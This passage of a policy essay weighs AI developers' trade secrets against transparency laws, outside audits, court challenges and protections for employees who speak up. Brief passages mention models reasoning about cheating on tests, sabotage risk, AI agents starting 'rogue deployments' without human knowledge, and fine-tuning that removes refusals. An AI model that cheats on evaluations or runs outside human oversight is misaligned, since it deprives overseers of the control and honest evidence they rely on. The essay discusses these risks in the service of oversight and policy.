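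A complete list of training works would be a serious loss for the developer because it would reveal which works the developer chose. It could also help people tamper with a model by planting manipulated text on sites that a developer is known to collect. A service that told a rightsholder whether one particular work was in the data would expose much less, although a rival could send it millions of queries. Copyright owners who want item-level answers now have to sue, and even then they may doubt the answers. In one such case, Meta listed only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training material, and according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*, the judge found it hard to believe that there were no more.

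Open-source advocates want disclosure for a different reason. They want to be able to study and rebuild a model, which the weights alone do not allow. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in October 2024. It requires the weights, the complete training code, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, including where the data came from and how the developer selected, labeled and filtered it. Some free-software advocates thought this too weak because it does not require developers to release the data itself. Neither the European template nor AB 2013 comes close to this standard. The European Act requires its summary even for open-source models, although it excuses them from some other paperwork.

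### Redaction in the frontier-safety laws

The state laws on catastrophic risk protect secrets differently. They require detailed documents and let the developer black out parts of them.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies most of its duties to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), allows redactions "necessary to protect" the developer's trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. The developer must describe and justify each redaction, as far as the reason for it permits,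 and must keep the unredacted text for five years.

The developer alone decides which redactions are necessary. SB 53 assigns no official to review them and gives the public no procedure for contesting them. The five-year rule presumably means the unredacted text will still exist if the attorney general sues, but a prosecutor who has seen only the redacted version may not know there are grounds to sue.

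Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, compared the California bill with bills then pending in New York, Illinois and Michigan. All four let developers redact trade secrets. Outside California, the attorney general could request the unredacted document, as could New York's homeland-security division. No bill required officials to request it or specified what they could do after reading it. The Illinois and Michigan bills would also have required an annual outside audit that covered the redaction rules. Hattingh doubted that an auditor hired by the developer would have the interest or the expertise to settle a disputed trade-secret claim.

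Not all of those bills became law in the form Hattingh compared. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it along the lines of California's statute. Illinois enacted a different bill, SB 315, in 2026. The comparison therefore shows the choices legislators had, but not who may see an unredacted document in either state today.

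### A test procedure redacted in full

Hattingh worries most about honest redactions. He imagines a developer that invents a new and very efficient way to test a model for severe risks. The procedure is a trade secret because its value comes from being secret. Even a partial description would expose it, since a competitor who knew only the basic premise could work out the rest. The developer may therefore redact the whole procedure and still comply with the law.

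Under SB 53, readers of that developer's report would probably still learn that a test took place, what the summarized result was, and that the method was a trade secret. Without the method, the result would be almost impossible to interpret. A finding that a model gives no useful help with a biological weapon is stronger evidence if experts spent weeks trying to get that help than if the developer ran a short multiple-choice quiz.

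He proposes barring developers from redacting a trade secret if its disclosure is "necessary to reasonably inform the public" about catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. Developers could still redact on other grounds, such as public safety, and a statute could expressly keep model weights exempt from disclosure. The developer would apply the standard first, then submit its redactions to the attorney general, who could challenge them after hearing the company and considering other ways to convey the same information. Similar procedures already exist in some states' fracking rules and in federal law on hazardous chemicals, which lets members of the public petition for a challenge.

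In the imagined case, the developer would first have to look for a way to explain how demanding the test is without revealing its premise. If there is none, the developer must publish the premise, and rivals will copy the test. This does less harm than copying a training method, since the public gains if every developer tests its models better. But the inventor loses a cost advantage, and a company that foresaw this might spend less on inventing tests or choose a cruder one that it did not mind publishing.

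In *Reconciling Trade Secrets and AI Public Transparency*, Keller and Aplin (2026) accept that the public has a right to know but oppose carving areas of public interest out of trade-secret protection. They expect such carve-outs to produce "uncertainty, over-inclusion and ineffectiveness". They would rely instead on new forms of third-party participation and public-interest stewardship.

Their charge of uncertainty is fair to Hattingh's clause, because reasonable lawyers could disagree about what it takes to "reasonably inform" the public about a test. He accepts that vagueness because nobody can list in advance which facts will matter for safety. Over-inclusion is less of a danger in his version, which applies only to catastrophic risk and could name exempt categories. The charge of ineffectiveness is the hardest to answer if a legislature adopts the exception without the review procedure,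 because a developer that wants to hide something would then conclude that the public doesn't need it. Hattingh still thinks the exception is more important than the procedure, because it affects what companies can later claim as property.

### When publication becomes a taking

In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), the Supreme Court applied the Takings Clause to trade secrets. The clause requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property. Companies that wanted to sell pesticides had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) their test data. Monsanto objected to rules that let the agency use the data to assess rivals' applications and publish some of it.

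The Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Takings Clause, but whether the agency had taken Monsanto's depended on when the company submitted them. Between 1972 and 1978 the statute promised confidentiality, which gave Monsanto a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" that the agency would keep the data secret, so publishing or reusing data submitted in those years could be a taking. Monsanto had no such claim for later submissions, because by then the statute warned companies that the agency might publish or reuse their data. The Court also declined to block the statute, since a company could seek payment through arbitration and then in court.

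Tobacco companies won a broader victory in Philip Morris v. Reilly (2002). A Massachusetts provision required them to report each brand's ingredients and allowed the state to publish the lists if that could reduce health risks. The First Circuit federal appeals court struck it down. Although the state had never promised secrecy, the court found that the companies could reasonably expect it, given the long American tradition of letting them keep their recipes secret. Hattingh fears that if legislatures let AI developers redact every trade secret for several years, a court may later treat that practice as a tradition too.

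Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, calls Philip Morris the only case in which a court has invalidated an entire statute for taking trade secrets without compensation. The precedent is weak because the two judges in the majority gave different reasons. One thought that publication destroys a trade secret and is therefore a taking in itself, or "per se". The other would have limited that rule to land and relied on the test from Penn Central (1978).

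Under Penn Central, a court weighs how much value the owner loses, whether the rule upsets reasonable investment-backed expectations, and the character of the government's action. The last factor is vague and lets judges consider the rule's public purpose. A law that required developers to publish training recipes would do badly on loss of value. A law that required them to publish safety-test results would do much better on both loss of value and the character of the government's action.

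### xAI v. Bonta

The first major test of these doctrines on an AI transparency law is a challenge to AB 2013 by Elon Musk's company xAI, which sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025. The next day, xAI posted a short summary of its training data that, by its own account, reveals no trade secrets, but it argues that the state might demand more.

In its *Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI claimed trade secrets in the sources and sizes of its datasets and in its methods of cleaning them. A rival that knew these facts could see what its own data lacked. xAI argued that forcing it to publish them is a per se taking or, failing that, a taking under Penn Central. It had begun investing in early 2023, about a year before a legislator introduced AB 2013, and the law applies to systems released since January 2022. xAI also argued that the law compels speech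 in violation of the First Amendment and is too vague because it never defines "dataset". It said consumers care how well a model performs and have no use for technical facts about data.

In *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, Hattingh (2026) thought the takings claims were weak. A developer with a clever filtering rule can disclose that it filters its data without disclosing the rule. He also questioned whether a company entering a new industry in 2023 could reasonably have expected no regulation, given that California already required disclosures about cleaning products, cookware and pesticides. The law's retroactive reach is harder to defend. California can describe disclosure as a condition of doing business in the state, but a company that offered a product in 2023 cannot now undo that choice.

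Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on March 4, 2026. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found xAI's account too abstract. The company had argued that differences between developers' datasets matter competitively, but had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. The defendants who had to say what was wrong with code they had not seen faced a similar demand for detail, but xAI can meet it much more easily because it knows its secrets and can ask to describe them to a judge under seal.

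xAI came closer on speech. The judge saw a "distinct possibility" that it would eventually win that claim, which is less than the likelihood an injunction requires. He treated the summaries as commercial speech, because they help customers choose between products, and so applied intermediate scrutiny. Under that standard the state must show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes its brief in support of a more relaxed test for laws that require accurate facts about products.

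The Ninth Circuit appeals court heard the case on November 18, 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand such information would end. Popular AI reports that the court had published no decision by November 28, and AB 2013 remains in force. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, and Judge Bernal has paused the rest of the case until the appeal ends.

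The speech claim matters more for other laws than the takings claim does. SB 53's trade-secret exemption protects it against most takings challenges, but would not protect it if the court held that compelled disclosures about AI models must pass strict scrutiny. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that opponents of the suit think such a ruling is unlikely, but fear it would endanger the safety-disclosure laws of California, New York and Illinois.

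California's best defense against xAI's takings claim is that AB 2013 requires only general descriptions. But such general summaries are disappointing to the illustrator looking for her drawings. If the state interprets the law more strictly to help her, it strengthens xAI's case.

### Musser's advice to lawmakers

Musser offers legislators four ways to reduce this risk. The first is to stop treating transparency as the answer to every problem with AI. Disclosing that a dataset is biased does not end discrimination, and companies might prefer a numerical standard of fairness that they could meet without revealing their data. An auditor or regulator would still need access to check that they met it.

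Where a law does require companies to submit secrets to the government, he advises against promising to keep them secret, because after Monsanto such a promise creates an expectation of secrecy. Villasenor takes the opposite view, that the government should promise confidentiality for whatever it must collect. A legislature could reconcile the two by promising confidentiality with stated exceptions, so that companies know from the start which facts officials may later publish. Some scholars doubt that this is enough, because they think the government may not make a company give up property in exchange for a license.

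Musser's third proposal is to give companies a way to claim compensation, such as arbitration. The Massachusetts tobacco law had none and was struck down entirely, whereas the pesticide statute survived. This proposal seems the most useful of the four because it turns a constitutional objection into a dispute about money. Compensation could be high if a law covered core training methods, but it should be modest for a redacted safety test.

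Finally, states should be ready to litigate. Governments do not always have to pay for property they take in an emergency, and they have traditionally had more freedom when they protect public health. Musser thinks those principles could arguably extend to a duty to disclose how a developer tests its most powerful models. No court has yet ruled on that argument.

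## Confidential access for auditors and regulators, and disclosure by employees

A developer will publish only what it is willing to let rivals read. An auditor or regulator who promises confidentiality can see more, including the passages the developer cuts from its public reports. The law professor Frank Pasquale made an influential case for this kind of disclosure in *The Black Box Society* (2015), a book about secrecy in search engines, credit scoring and finance.

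Pasquale described three ways companies keep outsiders from understanding what they do. Real secrecy is a physical or technical barrier, such as a locked door or a password. Legal secrecy is an obligation to keep information confidential, such as a nondisclosure agreement. Obfuscation makes information hard to find even when outsiders have access to it, as when a company answers a request with millions of pages. A law that only requires a company to hand over documents does not prevent obfuscation.

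His remedy was qualified transparency, in which the law decides who sees the information, how much they see and when. The audience can range from a few experts to the whole public, and disclosure can be immediate or delayed by years. For example, a regulator might read a full training recipe today, and the public might read it once rivals no longer want it.

Disclosure does little good if nobody can understand it, and critics of transparency often say that modern systems are too complex for outsiders to judge. Pasquale answered that companies often choose complexity because it protects them, and that regulators could forbid transactions too complicated to explain. This is a good answer for a financial product that lawyers put together, but a weaker one for a neural network, which even the people who trained it find hard to understand. An auditor therefore has to learn something useful about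 a model that nobody fully understands, and her chances depend on her access.

### What each level of access can establish

With black-box access, an auditor can find a fault in a model but can hardly rule one out. If she sends the model 10,000 prompts drawn at random from ordinary use and gets no dangerous answer, she can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A service that answers 100 million prompts a day could still give almost 30,000 dangerous answers a day, and an attacker, who chooses prompts deliberately, would get them more often than random prompts do.

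In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argue against relying on tests that show auditors only a system's outputs. An auditor with only this access cannot examine the system's parts separately, may draw misleading conclusions from the answers she happens to get, and learns little about how to repair a fault.

White-box access also lets an auditor inspect the model's weights and internal activity, so she can search for failures systematically. She can compute how small changes to a prompt would alter the chance of a forbidden answer, then pursue the most promising changes. She can also briefly retrain a copy on a few examples. If a model that used to refuse then gives expert help with a pathogen, the knowledge was probably already in the model, and a thief with the weights could extract it the same way.

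Developers sometimes offer an intermediate level of access, such as the raw chain of thought, which is the text a model writes to work through a problem before it answers. An auditor can find reasoning there about whether to cheat on a test that the model appeared to pass honestly.

An auditor needs access to a company's documentation, code, data and own test results, which Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box" access, to find out whether the company follows its own safety framework or how much AI has sped up its research. Inspecting the weights will not answer either question, so the company can leave them where they are, but the records may contain methods that a competitor could use.

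Casper and colleagues suggested that auditors could send commands to the developer's servers and receive results without receiving the weights, or could work on the company's premises. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, completed in 2025, normally requires developers who sign it to give outside evaluators adequate access, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). This can include access to internal activity, raw chains of thought and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The evaluators must follow strict security and confidentiality rules. Charnock and colleagues, in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), add that evaluators also need enough information and time, and that safeguards used in other industries could probably contain the security risks.

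These precautions are necessary because attackers target evaluators too. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, reports that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March 2026. In May, they probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake (METR, 2026). METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. If an evaluator works on the developer's own machines, attackers have less to steal elsewhere.

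### Legal rights to look inside

The EU AI Act gives a regulator confidential access to information about general-purpose models. Article 53 requires providers to keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, on request. The documentation covers the model's architecture, size and training methods, the origin and selection of its data, the computing power used, and evaluation results. This includes most of what OpenAI withheld from its GPT-4 report in 2023. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models.

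Under Article 91 the Commission can also demand further information it needs to check compliance, and can fine a company that supplies incorrect or misleading answers. If the documents are not enough, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access through the developer's ordinary interface or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article does not mention weights. Its wording seems broad enough to allow white-box tests on the developer's servers, though a company could contest that.

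Article 78 obliges everyone involved to protect trade secrets. Officials may request only the data they strictly need, and must secure it and delete it once they no longer need it. These limits partly address Villasenor's warning that a government store of developers' secrets would attract hackers, because a smaller store held for a shorter time is a less attractive target.

The public learns very little through this channel because the Act does not require the Office to publish the documentation or its own evaluations. People would mostly hear of problems through Commission fines or restrictions on models. The Commission's power to fine dates only from August 2026, and it is too early to judge how well the Office uses the information it can access.

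Illinois's SB 315 requires developers of the most advanced models to undergo an independent audit every year. The law also sets requirements for accessing, keeping and publishing the results, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Residents should therefore get a regular account of a developer's safety practices from someone other than the developer, which the European rules do not guarantee.

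The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws, compares the new auditors to accounting firms and points out that Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving Enron's books. The example is only partly reassuring, because Enron's investors had already lost their money. Accountants also have detailed standards, which AI auditors mostly lack. California passed two laws in 2026 to develop standards and bar unregistered firms from offering AI audits, and Virginia's legislature ordered a study of licensing.

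Access that depends on goodwill is easier to lose. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British government safety institute. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that neither company would let the institute test its new models. The institute did test an early version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2, released in November, so it had not lost all access. Confidential government review can also leave the public ignorant of the rules. The Trump administration declined to publish its AI security framework, and organizations from both left and right wrote to ask for it.

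### What METR found behind the redactions

Anthropic has let METR read unredacted versions of its risk reports, so METR's reviews are the best available test of confidential access. The first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covered a report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that could contribute to a later catastrophe. In it, METR considered how much Anthropic had redacted, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether it had balanced its interests fairly against the public's, and whether the redacted text affected METR's disagreements with the report.

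The redactions were small and covered details of data filtering, training, differences between model generations and internal research. METR agreed that publishing these details would plausibly help competitors, but it asked Anthropic to summarize the redacted evidence that one model was not dramatically more capable than its predecessor, which Anthropic did. Anthropic also fixed some issues elsewhere in the report, which is partly why METR's review listed six significant and 17 minor issues in an earlier draft but three significant and nine minor ones in the final version.

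Anthropic stated that it redacted text from a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 if the text would increase misuse, or if its commercial sensitivity outweighed the public benefit of publishing it. The company promised to ask every reviewer whether the redactions were appropriate. METR (2026) saw the five redacted passages and asked the company more than two dozen questions. A report can also omit evidence without visible redactions. Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research relied partly on a separate document, in which METR could see monitoring results and the questions from a staff survey. METR (2026) found in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the survey was too small and too crudely worded to be strong evidence.

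The same month, METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had shared their most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought, and other unpublished information for the report. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each then decided which of its unpublished facts METR could use, but none had a right to approve the public report. METR found that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

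METR acknowledged that it made concessions to get this access. Any company could have withdrawn before approving its information, and readers would not have learned that it had taken part. METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it left out some interesting supporting details. It avoided inviting comparisons between companies and sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither firmly defensible nor central. A regulator with a legal right to the information would have less need to make such concessions.

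By November the redactions had become much more serious. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its overall conclusions and a table describing the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, but it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

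Anthropic's reason is plausible, because an evaluator has to describe a company's research to show how fast it is going, whereas a finding about sabotage concerns the model's behavior. Toner had listed data on automated research among the information developers could share that overlaps little with their secrets, but Anthropic evidently sees more overlap.

Confidential access still gave the public information it would otherwise have missed. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review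 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Readers cannot check that judgment, however, and METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had already argued against relying on such verdicts. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she calls on evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible because there are no settled methods yet for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. If evaluators publish only conclusions, outside scientists cannot contribute, competitors cannot learn from each other's precautions, and outsiders cannot tell a lenient evaluator from a rigorous one. She accepts some redactions to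 protect intellectual property. Her argument is strongest for questions like research acceleration, where experts who see the same evidence may disagree.

### The dispute over publication rights

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September 2026 that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". A few days later, OpenAI promised evaluators "editorial independence". According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), both companies were meanwhile seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would take secrets to rivals. The proposed precautions included having employees watch evaluators work and barring an evaluator from working inside two companies at once.

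Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports the companies' replies. Anthropic said its previous evaluators chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but it kept the right to review and approve reports by firms new to the work. OpenAI denied wanting a veto over entire reports, and said it normally removed confidential details and evaluators were free to disclose any large cuts. The sources said both companies had wanted strict control until at least October 5, though one said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by October 8.

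Companies reasonably fear leaks, since an evaluator who spends months inside a company will learn methods that can be described in a sentence. They can address that risk by monitoring evaluators and restricting their other work. The risk doesn't justify letting companies approve evaluators' conclusions, because a company could then suppress a finding that contains no secrets.

The agreements that followed mostly separate the two. Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its results. OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November. One of them, Apollo Research, said that OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

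Another, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, set out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behavior. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. But Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. That restriction is hard to defend as protection for trade secrets, because it covers every result about these models, even a bare test score that would be useless to a competitor. Models can also be dangerous while they are used only internally, as METR's work on rogue deployments showed.

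Money is another source of pressure. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, but Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate the company from inside. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic considers pooled or government funding better.

### Employees who know the secret already

Employees can notice a danger that no evaluator has thought to ask about, but nondisclosure agreements usually forbid them to discuss it outside the company. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had also required departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI then abandoned the practice.

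Under 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), part of the 2016 act, a person is immune from liability under American trade-secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers disclosure in a court filing made under seal. Employers must mention this immunity in confidentiality agreements, or they cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from an employee they did not notify.

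The immunity has two large gaps for AI safety. It covers only suspected violations of law, and a model can be dangerous even when no one has broken the law. It also protects an employee from trade-secret claims but does not stop the company from firing her. The European trade-secrets directive covers a somewhat broader range of conduct, since it protects people who reveal "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" to serve the general public interest.

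California's SB 53 narrows both gaps. It forbids developers of the most advanced models from silencing or punishing employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Employees need reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, and may report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep anyone who uses it informed. The law protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer who finds a problem in another team's work may have to rely on weaker general laws.

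In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

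The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He answered that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. It is unclear from the public accounts what information the researchers passed on or whether OpenAI's policies allowed it.

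Even if the researchers are right, the two American statutes would give them little help with disclosures to METR. METR is not a government body or, in this role, anyone's lawyer, and it is not among the recipients SB 53 lists. Employees who speak to an outside evaluator therefore depend on what their company permits, which can be restrictive. Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, for example, Apollo may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

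A legislature could add registered auditors to the people whom employees may lawfully tell about a catastrophic risk, using California's new registry to identify them. Developers would object that a careless employee could disclose training methods along with the warning. The auditor would already have a duty of confidentiality, and the law could protect only the disclosure of information that the employee reasonably believes is needed to explain the danger.
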